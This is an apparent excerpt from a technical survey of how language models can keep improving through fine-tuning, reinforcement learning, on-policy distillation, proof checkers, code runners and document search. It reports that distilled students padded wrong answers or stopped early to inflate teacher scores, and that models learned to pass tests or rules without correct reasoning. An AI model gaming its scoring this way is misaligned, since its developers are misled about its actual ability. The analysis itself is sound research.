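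| Reinforcement learning, either way | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning without documentation, then reinforcement learning | 54.4 | 17.9 |

As with hints, the model could simply copy names that were in the prompt. Removing the documentation forced it to produce "kocito" from memory.

Reinforcement learning failed even when the training step used successful solutions that already contained the new names, so a lack of successes to reinforce was not the cause. To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues started from a version of reinforcement learning that closely imitated fine-tuning and scored 51.0%, then restored the standard features one at a time. Two of them each reduced the score to zero on their own. The first is clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability, whereas learning a new name needs a very large change. The second is GRPO's negative advantage for below-average attempts.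 The researchers suspect that this erases weak new memories before they can settle, but they haven't confirmed it.

Reinforcement learning helped once fine-tuning had stored the function names. In samples of 100 failures, the share caused by calling a made-up method on the library's arrays fell from 37% to 10%, but misremembered function names did not become much rarer. The model had learned to avoid relying on uncertain recall, but its recall had not improved.

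In the version most relevant to self-improvement, Qwen3-8B wrote its own exercises and tests from the documentation. After fine-tuning on these with the documentation removed, it scored 22.5% on tasks with one function and 8.7% on tasks with several. Absolute Zero, a self-play method that uses only reinforcement learning, scored zero. A stalled system might therefore do much of its own teaching if given documentation, though it would learn less than from well-made exercises. Even the best method fell well short of full recall. When given the documentation, the model without fine-tuning could solve 85.3% of the one-function tasks at least once in 64 attempts.

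### Why a stronger teacher can teach worse

Distillation does not simply copy ability, and a student can learn more from a lower-scoring teacher than from a higher-scoring one. Li and colleagues found clear cases of this. Their student was a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1. One teacher was the 7B model from the same series, and the other was JustRL-1.5B, a version of the student that had gone through further reinforcement learning. Although the 7B teacher scored slightly higher on mathematics, the student learned nothing useful from it, whereas training on JustRL-1.5B closed more than 80% of the gap between the student and that teacher.

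JustRL-1.5B then became the student. With the 7B model as its teacher, it lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning, even though the teacher scored slightly higher than it did. Distilling from its own earlier version had almost the same effect. In both cases, on-policy distillation copied the teacher's typical way of responding, regardless of the teacher's test scores.

Li and colleagues conclude that the student could learn nothing new from the 7B model because both had learned from the same data. This explanation partly restates the result, since the 7B model could clearly solve problems that the student couldn't. But a further experiment supports it. The 1.5B student improved much more when its teacher was a version of the 7B model that had also gone through reinforcement learning.

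The other obstacle is a mismatch between how the teacher and student reason. Li and colleagues taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two 4B teachers of roughly equal ability. The student did better with the teacher whose most likely next tokens overlapped more with its own. In a successful run with the DeepSeek models, the teacher and student shared about 72% of their 16 most likely tokens at the start and over 91% by the end. In failed runs this overlap hardly changed. One remedy was to fine-tune the student on 200,000 of the teacher's answers first, which raised both the overlap at the start of on-policy distillation and the final scores. Combining the two kinds of distillation makes sense because teacher-written text can introduce tokens that the student would rarely write.

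Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, propose a way to recognise a bad teacher. In on-policy distillation, each token the student writes gets a score:

token score = ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

They average the scores within each answer, and then calculate

informativeness = average for right answers − average for wrong answers

If this value is negative, the teacher on balance pushes the student toward wrong answers. That happened when the strongest of the four teachers, a 4B model, taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base. With a weaker 1.7B teacher, the value also started negative but later became positive, and the student did better.

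This effect is smaller than the paper suggests. The text says the strongest teacher's student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025, but the results table lists 9.4%. Averaged over seven benchmarks, that student scored 26.7%, compared with 28.1% for the weaker teacher's student. When the student model had already had more training, the strongest teacher produced the better student, but again by only about a point on average. A fairer reading is that a much stronger teacher brought almost no extra benefit.

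Informativeness also can't explain every failure. Li and colleagues checked how well their teachers' scores separated right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 75% of the time with the 7B teacher that the student learned nothing from, and 73% of the time with the successful teacher. Evidently, a teacher's scores can favor right answers without moving the student in a useful direction.

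Students can also exploit the scoring. Wang and colleagues saw some students pad wrong answers with filler, which dilutes the bad scores, and others stop after a safe opening sentence that the teacher scored highly. Both behaviors raised scores while accuracy fell. Limiting extreme token scores prevented most of this.

Even when on-policy distillation works, it may mainly make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. In Wang and colleagues' tests, distilled students outperformed the original model when given up to about 64 attempts at a problem, but the original had nearly caught up by 1,024. Yue and colleagues found that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve, but their models were trained on teacher-written text. Shenfeld and colleagues found an advantage that lasted up to 128 attempts, but they tested different skills, used a teacher with worked answers,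 and did not test as far as 1,024 attempts.

### After the first mistake

A stalled system most needs help with the problems it gets wrong, but on-policy distillation has a basic weakness on these problems. The teacher has to continue whatever the student has written, including its errors. Suppose a train covers 150 km in 2.5 hours and the question is how far it goes in 4 hours. If the student writes "Its speed is 50 km/h, so in 4 hours it covers", the natural next word is "200", although the right answer is 240. A good teacher may give some probability to stopping to correct the error. But if the student hardly ever does this, reverse KL does little to make it more likely.

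In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect by using a 4B teacher to train Qwen3-1.7B only on mathematics problems that the student solved at most 75% of the time. They tried several ways of adapting the model and both directions of KL divergence. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even as the student's probabilities moved closer to the teacher's. If increases and decreases were equally likely, the probability of all eight results moving in the same direction would be 0.0078.

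This figure overstates the evidence. Of the eight configurations, one used rewards without a teacher and another imitated reference solutions, so neither was on-policy distillation. The five most comparable runs give a probability of 0.063. Most of the tests used the 30 problems of AIME 2024, on which the original student scored 46.7% in one evaluation and 40.0% in two others. Three repeats of one configuration changed the score by −20.0, −6.7 and 0 points.

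Still, none of the repeats improved, and the same training code did work in an easier setting, where a 0.5B student learning from a 1.5B teacher went from 43.6% to 48.2% on school-level word problems. Since the student, the teacher and the difficulty all changed, we can't tell which of them explains the different result.

The hard problems weren't beyond the student's capacity either. In a sample of 800 problems, it solved 684 every time. On the other 116, putting a worked solution in its prompt raised its accuracy by 26.9 points. The student could use the right information when given it, but distillation on the student's own failed attempts didn't provide that information.

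Li and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by cutting off a student's long answers at various points and letting the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens of the student's text, but only two points higher after 16,000. If a teacher can no longer reach a correct answer by writing the rest itself, its token scores at that point are unlikely to be much use. This also helps explain why POPE, which started the student from a correct opening instead of the student's own mistakes, succeeded on problems the model had always failed. On-policy distillation would need something similar, such as stepping in before the first error or showing the teacher a reference solution.

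### Keeping knowledge outside the weights

Specific new facts are therefore the hardest thing to transfer, but a system may not need to store facts in its weights. Shenfeld and colleagues' best trained model did not quite match the untrained model with the right article in its prompt. In SE-Bench, Expel, a method that lets a model keep notes on past attempts and consult them later, scored 47.1% on the one-function tasks with Qwen3-8B. This beat fine-tuning alone but not fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. With the smallest model, which has 1.7B parameters, Expel beat every training method tested.

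In *Evolve* (Hovagimian, 2026), a 2B model answers users' questions, and a much larger teacher model writes a store of short encyclopedia-style articles for it. For each question, the small model names the subject areas and search terms, and the system looks for matching articles. If it finds none, the teacher writes one on the general topic, so that later questions can use it too. The teacher also sets how long each article stays valid, from minutes for a price to a year for a settled fact. The system renews an expired article only when someone needs it. From time to time, the teacher merges overlapping articles, which shrank the store by about a third.

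On three sets of 250 questions, the small model's accuracy rose from 20–33% to 60–84%. Reusing articles cut calls to the teacher by more than half, though the reduction will depend on how often users return to the same topics. Whole articles also worked five to nine points better than the arbitrary text fragments that many search systems retrieve.

Hovagimian has the system search for every factual question, because the small model gave confident wrong answers to 28% of a sample of 250 general-knowledge questions. This fits the evidence that models are bad at recognizing when they need help. The weak point is the teacher, which writes articles from its existing knowledge, so its mistakes go into the store and stay there until the article expires. Setting an article about a price to expire after a few minutes doesn't help either, unless the teacher can look up the new price.

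Without search, an image generator asked for the mascot of a recent world fair will make one up. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that looking up reference pictures every time helps on average but makes many images worse, because the generator also copies irrelevant details from the pictures. The team therefore first trains the generator on whatever it can learn, then trains a separate model to search only for what the generator can't.

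Training will never close some of the remaining gaps in a generator's knowledge. Of the 31,537 characters, places and other visual subjects in the collection of user requests, 93.1% appeared in only one request, which leaves very little to learn from. What to teach and what to look up depend on the generator and change as it improves. A search policy that helps a weak generator can make a stronger one worse, so the system has to keep checking what it still needs to look up.

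## What code runners, proof checkers and search tools can add

Some tools supply content, some judge what a system produces, and some do both. A search engine only returns documents, and a proof checker only accepts or rejects proofs. A simulator or a laboratory experiment does both. If a model predicts that a beam will hold 500 kg and the beam breaks at 430 kg, the result shows that the prediction was wrong and gives the right number.

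These tools also add different things to a loop. A proof checker adds verdicts that don't depend on any model's judgment, so it doesn't share the models' mistakes, but it adds no facts about the world. Documents add facts, such as the new field name in the hotel-booking service. A simulator computes the consequences of the equations programmed into it, which a model may be unable to do reliably. Only an experiment can add something that nobody knew. Code runners are mostly used to judge outputs, but they also compute results that a model might get wrong.

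### How much a verdict tells the system

A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average information in the verdict is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

| Success rate | Average information per verdict (bits) | Average attempts until the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 10 |
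| 1% | 0.081 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1,000 |

At a success rate of 0.1%, nearly every verdict is "wrong" and therefore easy to predict. A thousand verdicts provide only about 11 bits of information in total, and there is a 37% chance that 1,000 attempts include no success.

A written solution contains far more information than a checker's verdict. A 500-token solution carries 500 bits if the student would have given each token a probability of one half. Many of those bits only determine the wording, but others show the student which approach to take. A checker removes errors in judging answers, but the system still has to find good answers itself. A checker can still help a lot when the system already finds them fairly often, as Gemma 3 did on Qi and colleagues' puzzles.

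Checking each step greatly shortens the search for a solution. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt then succeeds once in 1,024 tries, so on average the model writes about 10,000 steps to get its first success. If a tool checks each step before the model goes on, the model needs an average of two tries per step, or 20 in all. This is the ideal case, because a tool can often check only whether a step is valid, and a valid step may not bring the model closer to a solution.

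### Code execution as the answer key

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Python code runner to supply answers that a self-play model would otherwise have to produce itself. One model sets and solves problems about short programs. For example, if a program reverses a list and drops the first item, the input [1, 2, 3] gives the output [2, 1]. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from a description and some examples. In the last case, the runner also tests the program on examples that the solver wasn't given.

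When the model proposes a program and an input, the runner runs the program on that input. It rejects the task if the program crashes, returns nothing or uses software packages that could damage the computer. It then runs the program again and rejects the task if the two outputs differ. If they match, the output becomes the answer key. Tool-R0's generator could write a wrong reference answer, as it did with the June flight, but here the key comes from running the program.

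The runner also helps tell hard tasks from broken ones, which Tool-R0 couldn't do. A task that passes the checks almost certainly has a correct answer, so if the solver always fails it, the task is hard. But the system makes little use of this, because it gives the task setter no reward for tasks the solver always fails. For other tasks, the reward is one minus the solver's success rate.

Zhao and colleagues started Absolute Zero's training loop with a single program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's overall score, which weights programming and mathematics benchmarks equally, from 40.2 to 50.4. The previous best model of this size, ORZ, scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 curated problems, but it started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. From that base model, Absolute Zero reached about 46.8, so its lead depends on the choice of base model. Coming that close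 to ORZ without any curated problems is still impressive.

The Coder model gained 15.2 points in mathematics but only 5.0 in programming. The code runner had only marked problems about programs, so it can't have supplied much mathematical knowledge. Practice at careful reasoning probably let the model use more of what it already knew. Even with reliable marking, a 3B model levelled off on tests similar to the training tasks, while 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 steps.

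### Rules that check each step

A model can reach the right conclusion by faulty reasoning, and a checker that looks only at the conclusion will reward it. *CoEvo* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) tried to prevent this in air-conditioning faults, medical diagnosis and legal cases. For example, a stuck valve may make a coil cold, which makes the air supply too cold. The solver is given the air temperature and has to trace the problem back to the valve.

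The oracle is a rule engine, a program that applies rules written by people. For each step, it returns "pass", "violation" or, if its rules don't cover the step, "abstention". The same Qwen3-8B model sets the problems by choosing a cause and working forwards to its effects, which is much easier for it than working backwards. The rule engine then confirms that the visible effects are consistent with only one cause.

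The solver writes several chains of reasoning for each problem. Where the chains contradict each other, the system runs a more compute-intensive check against the full details of the case. Disputed steps were wrong 42.5% to 46.1% of the time, compared with 7.2% to 10.6% for similar steps on which the chains agreed. Disagreement is therefore a good guide to where to check, though it misses mistakes that all the chains share.

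These results are for the air-conditioning faults. Reasoning counts as correct only if the conclusion is right, the steps satisfy the rules, and the steps are enough to establish the conclusion.

| Training | Correct reasoning (%) | Correct conclusion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 32.3 |
| Simple self-training, rewarded for conclusions | 37.9 | 79.7 |
| CoEvo with the model's own votes as judge | 78.8 | 87.0 |
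| CoEvo rewarded only for conclusions | 83.9 | 91.2 |
| CoEvo with a trained model as judge | 88.3 | 93.0 |
| Full CoEvo | 92.7 | 95.0 |

Simple self-training taught the model to reach right answers for wrong reasons. As training continued, the share of steps that broke the rules rose from 4.1% to 47.3%. But the self-trained version also lacked CoEvo's problem setter and rule engine, so its 55-point gap to the full system can't be attributed to checking steps alone. The version rewarded only for conclusions is a better comparison, and by that comparison checking steps adds about nine points.

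Across all three fields, the trained model averaged 82.1% for correct reasoning, against 71.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the two models' conclusions were about equally accurate. Claude had no training on these tasks. The test's scoring rules also come from the same body of knowledge as the training rules, which could favor CoEvo. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues had experts review the scorer's verdicts, and the experts agreed with about nine in ten. Rescoring the medical cases with an independent set of rules changed the result by only 1.1 points.

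However, someone has to write the rules, and the three engines needed 334 rules and 130 hours of expert time. That is a modest amount of work for a field that already has codified knowledge, but many fields lack it.

### Training against a proof checker

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A user writes a statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The statement that the square of an even number is even, for instance, looks like this:

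theorem even_sq (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (n ^ 2)

The first bracket introduces a natural number n, the second assumes that n is even, and the part after the last colon is the statement to be proved.

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind modelled on its game-playing program AlphaZero. AlphaProof needed far more formal problems than people had written. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that a version of the Gemini model translated about a million ordinary problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, into Lean. AlphaProof trained on some 80 million statements.

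Search and training then alternate. A neural network proposes possible next steps in a proof, and Lean either rejects a step or shows what is left to prove. The search follows the most promising branches until it proves the statement, disproves it or runs out of time. AlphaProof then trains on the proofs it finds, which makes the network better at guiding the next search. Because Lean checks each step, the system can find out whether the start of a proof is valid before it has produced the whole proof.

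For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof generates many variants and repeats the process on just these and the original. Solving the easier variants can teach it enough to solve the original. SOAR's practice questions work in much the same way, but SOAR needed known answers to the hard problems, while AlphaProof only needs Lean to check its proofs.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and the geometry system AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems, a result Google DeepMind (2024) reported as equal to a silver medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, much longer than contestants get.

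Later systems have gone much further. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a difficult university competition. According to *Numina Fuse* (2026), several systems had solved all 672 problems in a Lean benchmark by September 2026. AxiomProver and another system, Aristotle, have also produced Lean proofs for open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

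The Lean kernel checks a proof of an open problem by the same rules as a proof from a school exercise. It can therefore check these proofs even though it couldn't have found any of them. A checker doesn't have to be more capable than the system it checks, which is a major advantage over a teacher that has to solve a problem before it can mark the answer.

Many of these results involve checking finished work rather than training a model. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Lean version of Erdős Problem 1196 written by an agent called Gauss. Such a proof makes a result more trustworthy, but doesn't improve the model that found the result unless someone trains on the proof. Translation mistakes also matter more in checking than in training. A badly translated problem usually does little harm in AlphaProof's training, because the system can still try to prove or disprove the statement as written, but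 a wrong translation of a published result means that the proof is about something else.

### Documents, search results and human examples

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses one model in two roles. As Challenger, the model reads part of a web document and writes a question with an answer drawn from the text. As Reasoner, it answers the question without seeing the document. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the Reasoner's eight answers are right.

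Early in training, the Challenger used a passage about the solar system to ask for the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Later, it used the same passage to ask how far an alien planet must be from its star for its moon to cause perfect eclipses. The numbers in the question give about 149.7 million km, whereas the reference answer is 149.6 million km, which the passage gives as the Earth's distance from the Sun. The mismatch is harmless in this multiple-choice question, but it shows that the Challenger can take an answer from a document and attach it to a question the document doesn't answer.

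*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of human examples as the outside content. Its system, R-Few, extends R-Zero by showing the question setter up to five examples at a time. The solver also trains on the human examples of medium difficulty. R-Few uses 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 examples.

The two teams had nine benchmarks in common. These are the average scores for Qwen3 base models:

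| Method | Outside source | Tested by | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | Liu and colleagues | 41.9 | 49.5 |
| R-Zero | None | Liu and colleagues | 46.6 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Code runner | Liu and colleagues | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| Fixed question setter | 32B model | Liu and colleagues | 49.7 | 52.7 |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | Liu and colleagues | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Zero | None | Yu and colleagues | 48.2 | 53.7 |
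| R-Few | About 2,300 examples | Yu and colleagues | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few | About 11,600 examples | Yu and colleagues | 50.7 | 56.7 |

Only the comparisons within each team's results are controlled, because each team ran all the methods listed under its name on the same equipment. R-Zero's score for the 4B model differs by 1.6 points between the teams, which is more than the gap between SPICE and the better version of R-Few. Wei and colleagues list SPICE at only 50.2 and 53.9, figures they took from another paper. It is therefore unclear whether documents or human examples helped more, though both probably beat unaided self-play.

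SPICE's results table may also contain an error. For OctoThinker-8B, another of the models that Liu and colleagues trained, seven of SPICE's eleven scores match the best competing method's score to the decimal. One of these seven benchmarks has thousands of questions, so the matches are very unlikely to be chance.

A separate test measured how much the documents contributed. Across eleven benchmarks, the 4B model started at 35.8% and reached 40.7% with self-play alone and 43.9% with documents, so self-play accounted for about 60% of the gain. The type of document also mattered. The model averaged 53.4% in mathematics and 29.8% in general reasoning with only mathematical documents, and 44.4% and 37.0% with only general documents.

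The model may not have learned the facts in the documents. SPICE drew on each document about four times during training, and Liu and colleagues tested reasoning rather than recall. In SE-Bench, reinforcement learning completely failed to store new function names, which is another reason for doubt. The documents may have helped mainly by supplying varied questions with better answer keys. R-Few's examples seem to have helped in a similar way. R-Zero's questions became repetitive and then extremely long, while R-Few's stayed varied and steady in length.

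A system that can keep using its tool doesn't have to memorise anything. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) gives both the question setter and the solver a search engine for Wikipedia. The setter links facts from several pages into a question, and gets the highest reward when just one of the solver's five attempts succeeds. The solver can search during training and in the final test.

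All the methods compared used Qwen2.5-Instruct models and the same search engine and collection of pages. Averaged over seven question-answering benchmarks, the 3B Dr. Zero model got 32.6% of answers exactly right, almost the same as Search-R1 (32.7%), which trained on human-written questions. A version of R-Zero with search scored 25.6%. At 7B, Dr. Zero scored 37.2% and Search-R1 38.4%.

Dr. Zero still stalled, even though Wikipedia had plenty of new information left for it to use. The 7B model scored 36.6%, 37.2% and 36.0% in successive rounds, and the headline result is from the second. Further rounds brought little or no improvement for either model size. Yue and colleagues attribute some of the instability to a fault in how the software handled text between searches, which affected the 7B model more.

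### How tool-backed oracles go wrong

Many tasks have no checker. Python can't grade a business plan, and CoEvo's rules give no verdict on anything they don't cover. Partial coverage can still be useful. When Zhang and colleagues removed half of the rules from training, the share of correct reasoning on air-conditioning faults fell only from 92.7% to 85.6%. This may not hold in a field where the missing rules cover the most important cases.

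Formal checkers have a different weakness. They check a statement as written, which may not be what the person who wrote it meant. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. The equation x − 5 = 0 therefore has six natural-number solutions, from 0 to 5, and a model could answer x = 3 with a flawless proof. According to a DAIR.AI summary of the AlphaProof paper, the system that translated AlphaProof's training problems was right on the first try about 60% of the time. Proof checking thus shifts some of the work from reading the proof to reading the statement, which is usually much shorter.

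Tests for programs are weaker than proofs because they cover only some inputs. A program that fails on 5% of inputs will pass ten random tests 60% of the time. Training can make this weakness worse, because the system may learn to write programs that pass without being right. Absolute Zero's check for consistent outputs can also miss inconsistent programs. If a program returns one answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, its two test runs will agree 98% of the time.

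A document can be wrong or out of date. If the hotel-booking service's old manual is still in the collection, an oracle based on it will mark the old field name right and the new one wrong. Even a correct document doesn't guarantee a correct question, as SPICE's alien planet shows. *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question can look usefully difficult just because its reference answer is wrong. If the solver is right half the time and the reference answer is wrong, a reward for medium difficulty can treat the question as ideal.

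INFUSER estimates whether training on a question would improve the solver on a small set of problems with known answers. It compares how the question would change the solver's parameters with the change that would help on those problems, and rewards the question setter if the two changes point in the same direction. An 8B question setter trained this way produced better results in mathematics and programming than a fixed 32B one. Questions with wrong answer keys are less likely to earn a reward under this method, but it requires the set of problems with known answers.

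The main obstacles to physical experiments are cost and time. SPICE's Reasoner trained on about 655,000 marked answers, from 640 rounds of 128 questions with eight answers each. A laboratory running 100 experiments a day would need about 18 years to produce as many results. Experiments can partly make up for this by returning detailed measurements instead of only right or wrong. A simulator is much faster, but the system will learn any errors in the simulator's equations.

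## Whether the teacher becomes the next limit

An outside teacher may help a stalled system improve again, but the system may stall later. The argument is that training pulls a student towards whatever it learns from, and a student that exactly matches its source is only as good as that source. If so, the system will stop improving at the teacher's level, and its developers will need a better teacher. This limit is called a teacher ceiling, and a verifier can impose one too.

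A student that gives the same answers as its teacher gets the same marks, so it is hard to dispute that matching the teacher means having equal ability. The weaker premise is that training makes the student match its teacher but never surpass it.

### Drifting towards the verifier

A verifier might seem unlikely to impose a ceiling, since it only accepts or rejects what the student produces. But Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove that it can. They use linear regression, which predicts a number y from a list of inputs x:

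y = x · θ* + noise

The model has to estimate the true weights, θ*. The verifier has its own version of the weights, θc, called its "knowledge center". It never reveals θc, but accepts a data point if

|y − x · θc| ≤ r × |x| + σc

Here r sets how strict the verifier is (a smaller r is stricter), and σc allows for noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between θc and θ*.

The model starts with a fit to real data. In each round, it generates new data points from its current weights, the verifier filters them, and the model refits its weights to only the points that pass. If the model's values are lower than the verifier's, the verifier rejects more of the low values than the high ones, so the remaining points and the next model's values are slightly higher on average. Repeated yes-or-no judgments can therefore transfer the verifier's estimate of the right answer to the model.

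The theorem puts a limit on the expected squared distance between the model's weights and θc after k rounds:

distance² ≤ ρ^(2k) × starting distance² + sampling noise

Since ρ lies between 0 and 1, the first term shrinks towards zero. The noise also vanishes if the number of accepted data points keeps growing. The real data affect only the starting distance, so their influence fades. A stricter verifier speeds up the process without changing where it ends.

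If the verifier is unbiased, the model converges to the truth. If it is mildly biased, the model can improve at first, because filtering removes random error, but then it levels off or gets worse. If it is strongly biased, the model ends up worse than it started.

In a made-up example, the truth is 10, the verifier's centre is 9, and each round closes a fifth of the student's remaining distance to 9.

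| Round | Student starting at 6 | Student starting at 9.8 | Student starting at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 9.80 | 12.00 |
| 1 | 6.60 | 9.64 | 11.40 |
| 5 | 8.02 | 9.26 | 9.98 |
| 10 | 8.68 | 9.09 | 9.32 |
| 20 | 8.97 | 9.01 | 9.03 |

The student at 6 improves but never passes 9. The student at 9.8 starts closer to the truth than the verifier is and gets worse every round. The student at 12 almost reaches the truth in round five, then moves past it. That last student's accuracy would rise for several rounds and then fall, much like R-Zero's, though R-Zero may have declined for a different reason.

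Yi and colleagues also tried the process on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, keeping the 10% of images of each digit that a verifier rated most realistic. The best result was 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. The strongest verifier had trained on those 60,000 images, so the generator that started with 500 benefited from them indirectly. With weaker verifiers, image quality stopped improving early or declined.

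In another experiment, a small language model learned to summarise news. It improved for several rounds and then levelled off, which the paper presents as further support for the theory. But the verifier scored summaries against human-written ones, using the same measure as the final test, so a biased verifier is unlikely to have caused the plateau.

The theorem assumes one true set of weights, a model that trains only on its own filtered output, and a verifier that favours a particular answer. A language model that grades essays may well favour particular answers, but a proof checker accepts any valid proof, so it would not pull a student towards a mistaken view of mathematics.

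### Two ceilings in on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation explicitly pulls the student towards the teacher by training it to match the teacher's probabilities. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) measures how far this takes small models. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, and the students, which had 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters, received no reward for correct answers. In "thinking" mode, the models reasoned at length before answering, and in the other mode they answered directly.

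These are average scores in percent over two sets of competition problems and one set of school-level word problems. "Many" means 48 attempts at each competition problem and 32 at each word problem.

| Student and mode | Before, one attempt | Before, many | After, one attempt | After, many | Teacher, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct | 42.7 | 73.6 | 54.9 | 79.1 | 59.5 |
| 1.7B, direct | 29.4 | 64.6 | 44.0 | 72.5 | 59.5 |
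| 0.6B, direct | 4.8 | 51.2 | 32.8 | 59.3 | 59.5 |
| 4B, thinking | 53.2 | 76.8 | 65.1 | 85.5 | 85.7 |
| 1.7B, thinking | 35.8 | 66.4 | 39.2 | 62.8 | 85.7 |
| 0.6B, thinking | 23.8 | 59.1 | 29.4 | 52.1 | 85.7 |

The paper identifies two limits on the student. The first is the score it could reach with many attempts before distillation. Its single-attempt score after distillation stayed below that in all 27 combinations of training route, model size and benchmark. The second is the teacher's level, and smaller students fell further short of it.

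Comparison with the student's earlier reach is a very lenient test of a ceiling, because to break through, a student would have to solve more competition problems in one attempt than it had previously solved in 48. Comparing many attempts before with many attempts after is more informative. The many-attempt score usually changed little, but on AIME 2026 the 4B student in thinking mode went from 40% to 70%, or from 12 to 21 of the 30 problems. For the two smaller students in thinking mode, more problems dropped out of reach than came into reach.

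It is also hard to tell why the students fell short of their teachers, because every student was smaller than its teacher. A student may stop improving because it is too small, rather than because it has learned all it can from the teacher. The 4B student got much further than the 0.6B student with the same teacher, which suggests that the student's size was the limit.

Some of the shortfall in thinking mode came from students that failed to finish their responses because, early in training, they began reasoning until they hit the length limit. At every point in a typical response of this kind, the teacher's probability of stopping was no higher than about one in ten million, so its scores did not train the student to stop. On problems that a student answered both before and after distillation, its accuracy rose by 11 to 19 points.

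The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) presents distillation as a way to extend a student's reach. Its developers took one 8B model and continued training it either with reinforcement learning or with on-policy distillation from a stronger teacher:

| Training | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@64 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0 | 90.0 | 42.8 | 83.3 | – |
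| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 55.5 | 83.3 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 65.5 | 86.7 | 1,800 |

Distillation raised pass@64 where reinforcement learning did not, but each increase was only one problem on a 30-problem exam. It also raised pass@1 more than reinforcement learning did, in a tenth of the computing time. These figures are much better evidence that distillation uses compute efficiently than that it expands what a model can solve.

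Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, tested the same question much more thoroughly. They trained eight student–teacher pairs on two datasets each and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In mathematics, distillation raised pass@1 but lowered the score with the most attempts in 10 of 16 combinations of teacher and benchmark with one dataset and 12 of 16 with the other. One student gained 7.8 points in pass@1 on AIME 2024 but lost 16.7 points in pass@1024, equivalent to five problems. In programming and factual questions, none of the 32 combinations showed this reversal.

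The mathematics losses came from hard problems, where a small drop in the success rate has a large effect over many attempts. Ge and colleagues prove that such losses can occur even if the teacher is more accurate than the student on every problem. A student that matched this teacher exactly would improve on all of them. But the student uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update that helps with one can hurt another, and training may end before the student recovers.

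### Closer to the teacher but no better at the task

*Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that a small step towards a better teacher can lower the student's expected reward on the problem it is practising. This can happen because the teacher's scores depend on how the teacher would continue the solution, but the student has to finish it itself.

Suppose a student can solve a problem by a clever substitution, which it gets right 10% of the time, or by checking every case, which it gets right 50% of the time. It chooses the substitution 20% of the time, so it succeeds 42% of the time overall. The teacher is good at substitutions and nearly always uses one. If training leads the student to choose the substitution 30% of the time, its success rate falls to 38%.

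*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a more serious failure. Distillation improved accuracy by 16.2 points in an experiment with JustRL, but in one with Qwen3-4B, the student concentrated on a narrow set of faulty responses that the teacher scored highly.

What the teacher doesn't know at all is even harder to detect from the training scores. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse this case with three small neural networks. One network represents the truth, one is the teacher, and one is a student that learns only from the teacher. The truth depends on a hidden factor that the teacher can't represent. They compare two errors:

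imitation error = ½ × average of (teacher − student)²

true error = ½ × average of (truth − student)²

As the hidden factor becomes more important, the true error grows but the imitation error doesn't change. This follows almost directly from the setup, because nothing the student is trained on depends on the hidden factor. A developer who watches only the imitation error therefore can't tell whether the teacher is missing something. For example, if the teacher uses the hotel-booking service's old field name, the student can match the teacher perfectly and every booking will still fail.

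Some forms of self-play are also imitation. SPIN, a widely used method, starts with prompts and expert answers. In each round, the model writes its own answers, then trains to make the expert answers more likely relative to its own. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that this amounts to reducing a statistical distance between the model's answers and the expert ones. Once the two are indistinguishable, the model can learn nothing more from comparing them.

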